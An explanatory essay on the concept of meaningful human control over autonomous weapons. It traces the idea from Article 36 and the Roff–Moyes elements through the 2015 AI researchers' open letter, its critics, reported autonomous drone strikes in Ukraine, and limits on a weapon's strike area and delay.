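# Meaningful human control: the requirement for autonomous weapons and its extension to cars, privacy and security

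## What meaningful human control asks for and where the phrase came from

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people retain informed, timely and accountable control over what an autonomous system does. A British campaign group proposed it in 2013 for weapons that find and attack targets on their own, and AI researchers adopted the phrase in a 2015 open letter. Hardly anyone defends weapons with no human control, but people disagree about how much control is enough, who has to exercise it, and when.

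### Weapons, loops and the law of war

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. That person may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that drones are not necessarily autonomous, since a remote crew may make every decision about targets, and that autonomous weapons do not necessarily use artificial intelligence.

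One fairly old kind is the sensor-fused munition, the main example in Article 36 (2014). A commander picks an area and fires the munition over it. Its sensors then search for a set pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the munition strikes the first object that matches, with no further control by the commander after launch.

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. A group of government experts that meets under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has argued for two years over whether such a weapon must "identify" a target as well as select and engage it, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*. Selection is central to either definition and separates these weapons from decision-support systems, which recommend targets and leave the decision to a person.

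A weapon's critical functions are identifying a target, selecting it and applying force to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross brought that term into the debate, and its *Autonomous weapons* (2014) treated the possible absence of human control over these functions as the central issue. A weapon that steers itself but leaves all three functions to a person raises much less concern. The operator is the person who activates the system, supervises it or can stop it.

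International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three duties on anyone who attacks:

- Distinction: attack fighters and military objects, not civilians. An armoured vehicle is a lawful target, and a school bus with a similar heat signature is not.
- Proportionality: do not cause civilian harm that is excessive next to the military gain. A commander may not bring down a full block of flats to kill one sniper on the roof.
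- Precaution: take feasible steps to spare civilians. If a crowd walks into the target area, call off the strike.

The commander owes these duties for each attack, which in this law is the unit of violence whose legality somebody has to judge. No treaty specifies how large an area or how long a period one attack may cover.

People often sort weapons by the human's place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. With a person in the loop, someone must approve each strike. With a person on the loop, the weapon fires by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With the person out of the loop, nobody can step in after activation, as with a sensor-fused munition once it is in the air.

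These labels are handy, but they are a poor measure of control. Article 36 imagines a person who is in the loop but only presses a fire button every time a light comes on, knowing nothing else. An artillery officer who has chosen a small patch of ground, knows what is on it and fires a sensor-fused shell into it arguably has far more control over what happens, despite being out of the loop almost at once.

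### From "human control" to "meaningful human control"

Concern about losing human control over weapons predates the phrase "meaningful human control". In September 2009 four academics (Juergen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow) issued the founding declaration of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), and proposed talks on prohibiting armed autonomous systems. A year later an expert workshop in Berlin adopted a longer text, the Berlin Statement. Its supporters held that machines must never decide on the use of force, and that at least one human being must be personally and legally responsible for every such decision. They ended by warning of "the loss of human control" over security, lethal force and the conduct of war.

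The Berlin text passed by majority vote, and some participants disagreed with both its wording and the ethics behind it. The drafters also allowed for exceptions where automation in weapons "has long been customary" or where it protects lives from immediate threats, so even the strictest early version could still permit some machines that fire by themselves.

By then governments were also speaking of human control. In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". Article 36, a British organisation that works on the law of weapons, compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without human approval, as "only a small technical step". It considered this entirely legal, provided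 that the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly.

Both positions are consistent only if "human control" means very little. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) observed that someone always sets a few parameters of a mission. If that counts as control, no weapon will ever lack it. The paper therefore asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. Article 36 released the paper on 23 April 2013, the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (Article 36, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*, 2013).

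In a Commons debate in June 2013, the minister responding said that some defensive systems could run in automatic mode, but that a person was always involved in setting the parameters (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013).

The 2013 paper named three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's effects and why the system has proposed an object as a target. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

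The phrase spread quickly among diplomats. At least nine states raised some form of human control at the Convention's first expert meeting in 2014, and at least 27 did so a year later, according to *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a 2016 memorandum by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic.

### Two premises and four elements

The fullest early statement was *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an April 2016 briefing for diplomats by Heather Roff, then a research fellow at Oxford, and Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36. It starts from the premises that a machine applying force without any human control is broadly unacceptable, and that a human who merely presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding or awareness, does not really have control.

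Very few people would reject either premise. The first shows that some human control is necessary, and the second shows that the mere presence of a human is not enough, but neither establishes how much control is needed. To determine that, Roff and Moyes consider what makes any technology controllable, and they arrive at four elements.

Meaningful human control requires **predictable, reliable and transparent technology**. A predictable system behaves as expected within known limits. A reliable system seldom fails, and its failures are not catastrophic. A transparent system lets its user find out what it is doing and why. Roff and Moyes want such a system designed for the practical user and "not for an ideal user in a lab".

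To meet the requirement for **accurate information**, the user must understand the outcomes to seek and avoid, the technology, and the place where it will operate. A commander who fully understands a weapon but knows nothing about the town below it does not meet this requirement.

Meaningful human control requires **timely human action and a capacity for timely intervention**. A person must start the process while the information behind the decision is still valid, and something must be able to interrupt it. Roff and Moyes allow the interruption to come from a human, a process or another system, and "timely" may mean picoseconds or days, depending on the technology and the potential harm.

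**Accountability to a certain standard** requires one or more people to answer for what the system does. Whoever linked the information to the decision to act is accountable first, but the organisations that built and supplied the system also come under scrutiny.

All four have to hold to a sufficient degree. Article 36 (2016), a companion paper by Moyes, describes tests of sufficiency in each area that together determine whether the control as a whole is enough.

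The elements also apply at different times. Before a conflict, designers, buyers and trainers determine most of the first element, and they should issue guidance on where the system may operate, because a weapon that is predictable over open sea may be unpredictable in a city. During an attack, the second and third elements matter most, as the commander weighs what the weapon is likely to do in that place against the risk of unwanted harm and then chooses. Accountability comes afterwards. For the near term, Roff has suggested treating advanced autonomous weapons somewhat like the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. The handler of such an animal can be guilty of neglecting a duty to train and care for it, even though the handler does not choose its every movement.

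In the Article 36 paper, Moyes gives a legal argument for why a commander should judge each attack rather than make one judgement at the start of a campaign. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and those are people. A machine runs a process rather than applying the law, and a human anticipates the results of that process when judging whether the attack is lawful. Because that judgement concerns a specific military objective in the circumstances of the moment, a machine cannot go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. This argument has the merit of not depending on how capable the machine is, since even a targeting program that never made a mistake would not be a person to whom the law is addressed.

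### A second list, drawn from existing weapons

A year earlier, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, had started from how soldiers, pilots and crews control the weapons they already have. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), they identified three essential components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful. Third, designers, testers and trainers have done their work well enough that the operators can control the weapon effectively.

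Most of this matches Roff and Moyes, with two differences. Horowitz and Scharre treat accountability as a result of a conscious and sufficiently informed decision, rather than as a separate component, because the person who made the decision can answer for it. They also do not require a means of stopping an attack. They were responding to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which in 2014 had asked for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. They noted that a rock cannot be called back once thrown, and that armies have lacked perfect awareness of the target area since at least the catapult. Since almost every weapon in history fails this definition, it can't show what is new about autonomy.

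That is a strong point against the 2014 wording, but a weaker one against Roff and Moyes. A rock is in the air for only a few seconds, while the case for an off switch gets stronger the longer a weapon searches by itself. Moyes asks for one mainly where a system may run for a longer period.

Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether meaningful human control adds anything to the law. On one view, it is a design principle that helps people comply with their existing duties. On the other, it is a new duty, and a weapon that satisfied distinction, proportionality and precaution could still be unlawful if it lacked such control. Article 36 conceded in 2013 that the existing rules do not explicitly require it, which is why it wanted a treaty.

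### A ship's gun

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry against incoming missiles, is a good test case. According to Horowitz and Scharre, at least 30 countries have similar defensive systems for ships, vehicles or bases, and have used them for decades with little controversy. An attack may come too quickly for a human to respond, so in automatic mode nobody approves individual shots. The crew controls the gun through rules set beforehand, the decision to switch it on, and live supervision with the power to switch it off.

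The technology does well on the first element because the gun has one narrow job and few things at sea resemble an incoming missile. Mistakes are still possible. In 2003, early in the Iraq War, the American Patriot system, a land-based air defence weapon, mistook two friendly aircraft for targets and shot them down, killing the pilots.

A trained crew has much better information in open water, where it knows roughly what is around the ship and what the gun will react to, than in a busy strait with airliners overhead and fishing boats on every side.

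The requirement for timely action is harder to meet. A person switches the gun on, which satisfies the first half of the requirement. But a supervisor who sees the gun turn towards the wrong aircraft may not have time to prevent the first burst, and switching it off would mainly protect later targets. Human control therefore depends mostly on making a good decision about whether to activate the gun.

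When the gun works as designed, the officer who put it into automatic mode is accountable for doing so. Accountability is less clear when the gun malfunctions, and Horowitz and Scharre cite the Patriot case as a real example. Humans had built, tested and deployed the system, but none of them had chosen those two targets.

So the gun probably passes in open water while there is a threat of missile attack, but probably not if it is left in automatic mode in the crowded strait. The four elements apply more to the use of a weapon in a particular place than to the weapon itself, so a verdict on "Phalanx" in general would not mean much.

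### Is "meaningful" an empty word?

The most common complaint about the phrase is that "meaningful" has no fixed meaning. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), called the word an inherently subjective concept. Some people take it to require an operator who makes every critical decision, while others are satisfied by good design and reliable performance, even if nobody approves the individual strikes. Horowitz and Scharre feared that the phrase would be "an empty platitude" that would appear to settle the question while leaving everyone free to interpret it differently.

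Moyes accepts the description but denies that it is a fault. In the 2016 Article 36 paper, he replies that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would also leave open which elements of control states will insist on. The word marks a threshold and leaves its level to negotiation. UNIDIR offers some support for this view, noting that treaties on the law of war already rely on terms such as "unnecessary suffering" without defining them.

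This seems right as a defence of a negotiating text. It is less useful to an engineer or officer who has to decide about a weapon next month, and Moyes admits that it is unclear how much information about the surroundings is enough.

The phrase's openness has also let people with opposite aims use it. Article 36 (2015) told diplomats that it certainly did not regard meaningful human control as a framework for developing fully autonomous weapons, and that it would be very hard for such weapons to meet the standard. In *Magnifying human confusion*, written for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law about a decade after the phrase appeared, Roff describes an imaginary combat aircraft that flies out, assesses threats, chooses a munition, fires and returns on its own. She thinks it could be entirely permissible under the same standard. In her view, control consists of the processes and rules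 that people build around a weapon, and never meant that a person had to pull the trigger. She also reports that Moyes privately called the phrase a "political concept", designed to bring states into talks. It did, but by her account ten years of talks produced little clarity and a set of "sliding goal posts".

### Does accountability control anything?

Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, makes a more specific criticism of each of the three requirements of 2013. She argues that the first adds nothing because commanders already have a legal duty to gather information. The second, a positive human action for each attack, would count as control but would lose the speed that makes autonomy worth having. The third, accountability, is important, but she argues that it is not control because it comes into play after the attack, and meaningful control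 must have some effect on how the system behaves.

She is clearly right about a weapon already in flight, since the prospect of a court martial will not change its course. Roff and Moyes would answer that accountability also works in advance, because people who know they will face consequences design, test and deploy weapons more carefully. This works only if they believe in the consequences, and it affects the weapon only through what they do. It seems fairest to treat accountability as a reason to expect the other three elements to hold, not as a substitute for any of them.

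Trabucco proposes looking for human control across the whole life of a weapon, in its design, in the planning of the operation and in the engagement itself. This is closer to Roff and Moyes's division into before, during and after than her criticism of the 2013 list might suggest. She opens with an invented case in which a drone detects enemy fighters in a vehicle fifteen seconds from a residential area and requests permission from its operators to strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left, and with one second left the drone fires anyway, killing six noncombatants. She says it is wrong to ask only whether that operator had control. Long before the flight, somebody had built a weapon that could fire without an answer, and somebody else had authorised it to strike in that area.

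## The 2015 open letter calling for a ban

On 28 July 2015, AI professors Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales announced an open letter at IJCAI, a leading AI conference, in Buenos Aires. They wanted the United Nations to support a ban on autonomous weapons, which states had discussed in Geneva that April. Until then, mostly diplomats and campaigners had used the phrase "meaningful human control". The letter, which thousands of AI researchers have signed, ends with those words.

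### Authors and signatories

The letter was Russell's idea, according to an NPR report carried by GBH (2015), and Communications of the ACM (2015) named him as one of its primary authors. He had spoken at the April meeting as an AI expert. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a later essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he recalled that treaty supporters in his field left the meeting thinking they needed "more than PowerPoint presentations". The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, helped organise the letter and hosted it.

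The press release, Robohub's *World's leading AI and Robotics researchers join forces to call for ban* (2015), reported that over 1,000 AI and robotics researchers and nearly 1,000 other people had signed the letter. A day later Max Tegmark (2015), one of the institute's founders, put the numbers at over 1,700 and over 11,000 in *Open letter on AI weapons*. By 15 January 2016, 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others had signed, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015), which the campaign later updated. Russell gave 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others in 2022. In May 2026 the letter's own page, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), showed 34,378 signatures in all.

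The researchers who signed the letter included Geoffrey Hinton, Richard Sutton, Demis Hassabis and 21 of his colleagues at Google DeepMind, and 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics associations. Heather Roff, who helped write the four elements of control a year later, also signed. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, Steve Wozniak and Noam Chomsky got most of the press attention, but they signed as "other endorsers".

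The Future of Life Institute's list of signatories, *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016), describes email checks, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by staff. The totals are therefore probably accurate, but the number of researchers is more informative because anyone could sign. Those researchers were well placed to judge whether such weapons were feasible, but most of the letter is about arms races and treaties, where few of them had special expertise. Russell was an exception, having spent over a decade on verification for the nuclear test ban treaty.

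### What the ban would cover

The letter opens with the usual broad definition of autonomous weapons. Its example is an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet set criteria and kills them. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones "for which humans make all targeting decisions". The call for a ban comes only in the final sentence and covers "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", a narrower category than the opening definition.

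The word "offensive" exempts defensive systems. Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher who had once supported the campaign for a ban, objected that navies already use such weapons, including the ship-mounted Phalanx gun. In *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly*, Walsh (2015) replied that Phalanx is defensive and that the signatories did not object to defensive weapons.

In the same article, which also ran in The Conversation, Walsh cited the Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry robot in the Korean demilitarised zone, as proof that robots can already kill without a human. In automatic mode, he wrote, it will kill a person up to four kilometres away who does not unambiguously raise their hands. But a gun that guards a border is plainly defensive, so the letter, read literally, would not ban it, although Russell told NPR that the idea of robots tracking and killing humans was "repulsive".

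Russell seems to distinguish weapons by their target instead. He told Communications of the ACM that nobody was discussing a treaty against smart anti-missile missiles, "as they don't kill anyone", and he repeated this exemption in 2022. The sentry robot is lawful under Walsh's test but not under Russell's. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a problem for both tests, since a defensive system killed people. It is also hard to tell a machine's purpose by examining it, because the same drone can defend a trench or attack a village.

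The word "beyond" matters even more, and the phrase it introduces can be read in two ways. It may limit the ban to autonomous weapons that escape meaningful human control, which would allow a weapon that finds its own targets as long as people keep enough control over it. Or it may describe all offensive autonomous weapons, on the assumption that none of them is under such control. Supporters have read it both ways. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, written by a signatory, called the phrase "the difference that makes the difference" and took it as a limit on the ban. Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an August 2015 essay by Peter Asaro, described offensive autonomous weapons in general as ones that could fire "without meaningful human control".

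The letter does not define meaningful human control in a way that would settle this. Walsh explained that the drafters had deliberately left "autonomous" vague to give diplomats room to bargain, and he admitted that a "fire and forget" missile already sounds a lot like autonomy. The same excuse would apply to "meaningful human control". Still, a reader cannot tell from the letter whether a sensor-fused shell fired at a small, well-observed patch of ground would be illegal.

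Signing the letter also doesn't commit anyone to refusing military work. Russell said it could be morally consistent to argue for a treaty against AI weapons while developing them, for instance to defend against an unprovoked AI attack by a larger enemy.

### The argument, step by step

The drafters first claim that deploying autonomous weapons is feasible "within years, not decades". That claim was bolder in 2015 than it looks now. Russell recalled that Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel peace laureates were talking about 20 to 30 years, while his robotics colleagues said "18 months, tops". He reasoned that the parts already existed: small aircraft, light explosives, software that tracks people and vehicles in video, and programs that make tactical decisions. He also thought a weapon was in one way easier to design than a self-driving car, because the car must not make mistakes,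 while armies would be content with a weapon that works 80% of the time.

The weapons will also be cheap. Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials, so the drafters expect them to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Russell later pointed out that if every drone needs a pilot, the number of pilots limits the number of attacks. Without that limit, one person might release a million small quadcopters from a shipping container, each carrying a few grams of explosive. He acknowledged that the scenario is speculative, but it gives a reason for human control that doesn't depend on the machine's judgement, which is that requiring a person for each attack keeps mass killing slow and expensive.

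The letter then calls an arms race "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushes ahead with AI weapons, but it gives no argument for this. Russell found some support for the claim in Geneva, where the American and British delegates disliked his presentation. He suspected this was because they wanted to stay ahead of any enemy with AI weapons. But his favourite precedent is evidence against the claim. In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons unilaterally, having become convinced that they would reduce American security. A major power can therefore leave an arms race if it comes to believe that cheap weapons of mass killing mostly help its weaker enemies.

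The drafters infer from the arms race that the weapons will reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. Mark Gubrud, a signatory who studied peace and war at the University of North Carolina, dismissed the danger from small actors, saying that autonomy would not let North Korea defeat the United States. This is true but doesn't fully answer the drafters' concern, because the uses in the letter, assassination and the killing of ethnic groups, don't require defeating an army.

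On the day of the letter's launch, Walsh wrote in The Conversation that a ban would not stop terrorists, but they would have to develop the weapons themselves instead of buying them. He also wrote that a few lines of code could turn an autonomous car into a weapon. If so, having to develop their own weapons would not hinder terrorists much.

The drafters also write that most AI researchers do not want to build weapons and fear that others who do will provoke a public backlash against AI. The late legal scholar Ian Kerr granted that this could look self-serving, but he valued the letter for moving the question from efficacy to morality. That praise seems generous, because nearly all of the letter's argument concerns consequences, and the drafters never argue that it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill.

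The letter's final argument is that scientists have supported such bans before. Chemists and biologists backed the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and physicists backed those against blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space. The ban on blinding lasers is the closest precedent in timing, because it came into force in 1998, before armies had used the weapons on the battlefield. Walsh conceded that states have breached or failed to ratify other bans, such as those on landmines and chemical weapons, but argued that stigma has still limited the use of those weapons.

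The precedents don't settle how inspectors would identify an autonomous weapon. Inspectors can identify nerve gas by its chemistry, but an autonomous drone and a remotely piloted one may be the same aircraft with different software. Remotely piloted drones would stay legal. Ryan Gariepy, whose company Clearpath Robotics was the first to endorse a ban, conceded in IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that he knew of no feature an outsider could easily audit to tell a fully autonomous system from a semi-autonomous one.

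### Ackerman's objection

Within days of the letter, Evan Ackerman, an editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, made two arguments against a ban in "We Should Not Ban 'Killer Robots,' and Here's Why".

Ackerman's first argument is that a ban can't work. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* reported his reasoning that the research will go on regardless, because nearly everything an armed drone needs, such as longer endurance, more autonomy and bigger payloads, is also useful in a delivery drone. He thus accepted the letter's premise that the technology is cheap but drew the opposite conclusion from it.

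Walsh did not dispute that the technology will exist. He pointed out that surgeons correct eyesight with lasers that could blind people, yet no arms manufacturer sells blinding lasers. He expected stigma and the penalties for a breach to keep conventional armies from using autonomous weapons. This is a fair answer for armies and arms companies, but it depends on people being able to tell when someone has broken the rule, which is the problem Gariepy raised.

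Ackerman's second argument is that machines may become more careful than soldiers. Sensors could answer questions that rules of engagement raise, such as whether the target has a weapon, whether it is pointed at you and whether it has been fired. He compared armed robots to self-driving cars, arguing that you should let a car drive if it is even 5 percent more likely to keep you safe than you are, and that we might be obliged to develop armed robots if they could reduce casualties. In August, Georgia Tech (2015) publicised a separate article that also called a ban premature, because such systems might harm fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

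Russell answered, most fully in his 2022 essay, that this assumes people will use autonomous weapons much as they use piloted drones. If they use them more often, or against different targets, better aim may not help. If a machine kills half as many civilians per strike as a human crew, but strikes become so easy that an army launches ten times as many, civilian deaths rise fivefold. Russell came to think that focusing on accuracy had misled both sides, including the campaigners, who had started with the fear that robots would shoot children holding toy guns.

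Ackerman's two arguments are also in tension. If the parts are so common that no treaty can keep them from people with bad intentions, then nobody can make those people install the careful software either. His case for ethical robots is about disciplined armies, not the people he says a ban could not stop. The claim about accuracy is empirical and could still prove right for a well-tested weapon in a simple setting, and the letter contains no reply to it.

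### Asaro's case and the 2017 letter

Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, made much of the legal argument that the open letter lacked. In his Scientific American essay, he doubted that software could tell civilians from combatants in complex surroundings or judge whether an attack was proportionate. He also warned of a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm. He argued that if nobody knows which targets a weapon will select and its effects are unpredictable, no one would be to blame for the killing.

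As stated, Asaro's argument goes too far, because somebody still switched the weapon on. Russell notes that defenders of these weapons reply that the people who launch an attack either intended the crime or were criminally negligent, and that the law already covers both. Asaro's argument is stronger when a careful commander's well-tested weapon does something nobody could have foreseen.

He also warned of dangers to international stability. Enemies could hack a weapon or deceive its sensors, and two automated forces could escalate a conflict before any human decided to. Unlike the drafters, he raised the moral question directly, asking what human life is worth if machines decide who dies.

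In August 2017 Walsh released a second letter, this time from the founders of AI and robotics companies. It was first signed by 116 founders from 26 countries, and by 25 August it had 126 from 28, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company founders demand UN action on killer robots*. Musk, Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio all signed. Walsh said he wanted to show that industry shared the researchers' concerns, and to put pressure on states after the UN cancelled the first meeting of its new expert group because a few countries had not paid their dues.

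The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) is weaker than its reputation. The founders who signed it describe the dangers and implore states to "find a way to protect us all", but the terms "ban" and "meaningful human control" do not appear. The call for a ban was in the accompanying press release, as Fortune (2017) noted at the time. A founder could therefore sign the letter without taking a position on how much control people should keep.

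Gariepy, the first to sign the letter, told IEEE Spectrum, speaking only for himself, that he wanted records that trace a lethal action to the person who authorised it. He also asked whether that person is authorising the release of one weapon or the pursuit of a target for a set time.

### The forecasts and the war in Ukraine

Readers can check some of this against reporting from 2025 and 2026 if they separate weapons that chose their own targets from weapons that only steered themselves.

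Steering is by far the better established of the two. An operator picks a target and software guides the drone through the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Russia and Ukraine both use it routinely, according to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. In November 2025 a Ukrainian drone hit a probable Russian tank this way after losing contact with its operator. Ukraine's defence ministry claimed in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and said that a human decides whether to use the technology. These drones are not autonomous weapons in the letter's sense, because a person still selects the target.

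The best-documented strike of the other kind took place on 6 July 2026. Russian operators launched about half a dozen small drones towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. The drones had no radio link to the operators. Software on one drone chose what to hit, most likely the propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three civilians.

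The New York Times reconstructed the attack from wreckage and interviews. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and investigators could read the unencrypted code specifying what the drones had been trained to attack. Much of this evidence comes from officials in Ukraine, which is a party to the war, but it is physical and quite specific. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called it the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting.

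Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) describes the same strike as a "less comprehensive form" of autonomous targeting, since people chose the petrol station and the software chose only the aim point. The facts are hardly disputed, but it remains open whether naming a place counts as selecting a target. Under the Red Cross definition, it does not if the user neither chooses nor knows the specific object. The operators also could not call the drone back, and they had sent it to a place where civilians were sheltering. The strike seems to fail any serious test of meaningful human control, so the 2015 ban would have covered it on either reading of "beyond".

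The evidence on the V2U, a Russian drone reportedly in the field since early 2025, is less direct. Ukrainian analysts found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage, and versions recovered late that year lacked the communications equipment that would suggest an operator. Salon's writer, a weapons specialist, takes the drone to be fully autonomous. Without a radio, nobody could intervene after launch, but its absence doesn't show how the drone found its target. The International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, the V2U navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. A drone could do that on its way to a point that a person had chosen.

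Russell's earlier claim that Turkish Kargu drones had autonomously attacked retreating fighters in Libya in 2020 has even weaker support. He quotes the words "hunted down and remotely engaged" from the UN report, but "autonomously" is his own addition.

The letter was right that autonomous weapons were not decades away. As late as 2017, a Russian ambassador told Russell that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. The letter was also right about cost. Investigators found that two of the Zaporizhzhia drones contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer that sells from $249 and that students can buy.

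Autonomous weapons have not yet become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow." Drones with AI functions appear to be a small percentage of the millions that Russia and Ukraine have deployed, although nobody has reliable numbers, and drones that choose their own targets must be rarer still. The two countries are certainly racing each other, but much of the pressure comes from jamming, which makes a drone that needs no radio link valuable whatever other powers are doing. A race between two countries already at war is also weaker evidence for the letter's prediction than a global race would be. The letter's example was a quadcopter that hunts people by type, whereas the software at Zaporizhzhia was apparently looking for propane tanks.

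## Setting limits in distance and time

In their 2016 briefing, Roff and Moyes left open "how far away in distance and/or time a human has to be" from a use of force for it to count as being under human control. A single figure, such as a maximum range or a number of minutes, can't answer this question, because at least three different gaps can exist between a person and a strike.

Remoteness is the distance between the operator and the target. The strike area is all the ground, sea or sky where the weapon may hit something without a further human decision. The delay is the time between the last human decision and the weapon's effect. For a given weapon, one of these can be very large while the other two are close to zero.

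### Remoteness, strike area and delay

A remotely piloted drone does worst on remoteness, since its crew may sit on another continent. But a person picks out one vehicle on a video picture and fires at it, so the strike area is hardly bigger than the vehicle and whatever is next to it. The delay is the time the command takes to reach the aircraft plus the missile's flight time. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) put the lag between a user's decision and a weapon's response at milliseconds to minutes in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross.

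The crew of a ship's defensive gun is beside the weapon, and the gun can only hit things fairly close to the ship. The delay is harder to measure. Each burst takes seconds, but if the crew switched on automatic mode in the morning and the gun fires at noon, their last active decision was hours earlier. Whether that matters depends on whether someone has been watching the whole time with a real chance to stop the gun.

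*Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) defines a loitering munition as one that stays over an area for a prolonged period and waits for targets to appear. Its example is the Israeli Harpy, which the manufacturer markets as an autonomous weapon. When such a munition picks its own target, it can strike anywhere in the zone it searches and at any time during the search.

A moored sea mine looks well controlled by the measures of remoteness and strike area. The sailors who lay it are directly above the place where it will explode, and it threatens only ships that come near. But it may go off months later, under a ship that nobody had in mind when they laid it.

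| Weapon | Remoteness | Strike area | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Up to thousands of kilometres | The chosen target and its immediate surroundings | Usually seconds, sometimes minutes |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | A few kilometres at most | Air and water close to the ship | Up to hours without close supervision |
| Loitering munition that selects its own target | Varies | The whole search zone | Up to hours |
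| Moored sea mine | Almost none at laying, any distance later | Water close to the mine | Up to months or longer |

The drone's operator is by far the farthest from the target when deciding to strike, but has the best idea of what the weapon will hit. Strike area and delay matter more than this distance because they determine how much the situation at the time of the strike can differ from the one the operator had in mind.

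Boulanin and colleagues reach much the same view. They use the term "cognitive distancing" for the user's uncertainty about what the weapon will strike, when and where. Longer delays and larger areas generally increase this uncertainty. The study treats physical remoteness as a separate ethical concern, because people may feel less responsible for what they do from far away. Long-range missiles and piloted drones raise the same concern. The study adds that machine-learning software can make a weapon unpredictable at any distance and over any period if the user cannot explain how the software works.

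Distance still matters indirectly, because a remote operator needs a radio link, and an enemy who jams it can take away the operator's ability to choose or cancel. The harm comes from that loss rather than from the distance itself.

### One attack, one decision

Requiring a new human decision for every attack would limit both strike area and delay. Roff and Moyes want this requirement, under which a weapon may not go from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to. Armed forces plan at the strategic level (the war), the operational level (a campaign) and the tactical level (a particular engagement). Roff and Moyes place the duty to decide at the tactical level because it is the lowest level at which the law requires a human judgement. A general who orders a month-long campaign against enemy armour does not thereby control the strike on any particular tank, even if the general can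 explain the order well.

This repeats the argument from the first Additional Protocol and adds the inference that its drafters expected people to take precautions for each attack.

The rule is of limited use because it is unclear where one attack ends and another begins. No treaty defines the size of an attack, and a single attack can involve several shots at several objects. Existing practice suggests some boundaries, but autonomous weapons make them harder to apply because they could strike widely scattered objects that have only their class in common.

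Suppose an army sends out weapons to destroy every rocket launcher in a province over a weekend, and calls this one attack. A commander has made one judgement, so the rule is formally met. But she knew almost nothing about the streets where the launchers would turn up, so she couldn't weigh civilian harm against military gain there. Distinction, proportionality and precaution still apply in name, but no person applies them to the actual strikes. Roff and Moyes warn that a broader idea of "attack" dilutes the law in this way. Compliance becomes easy if users can stretch the law's terms to fit each new machine, so they also think it is not enough to say that autonomous weapons must comply with the law.

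Lawyers also disagree about when an attack starts. One view is that it starts whenever the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues prefer the moment of activation, because from then on anyone or anything in the area that fits the weapon's target profile is in danger, whether or not the sensors have detected it. They draw on an older discussion of mines. In a 1982 survey, members of the International Society of Military Law and the Law of War generally felt that an attack occurs whenever a laid mine directly endangers a person.

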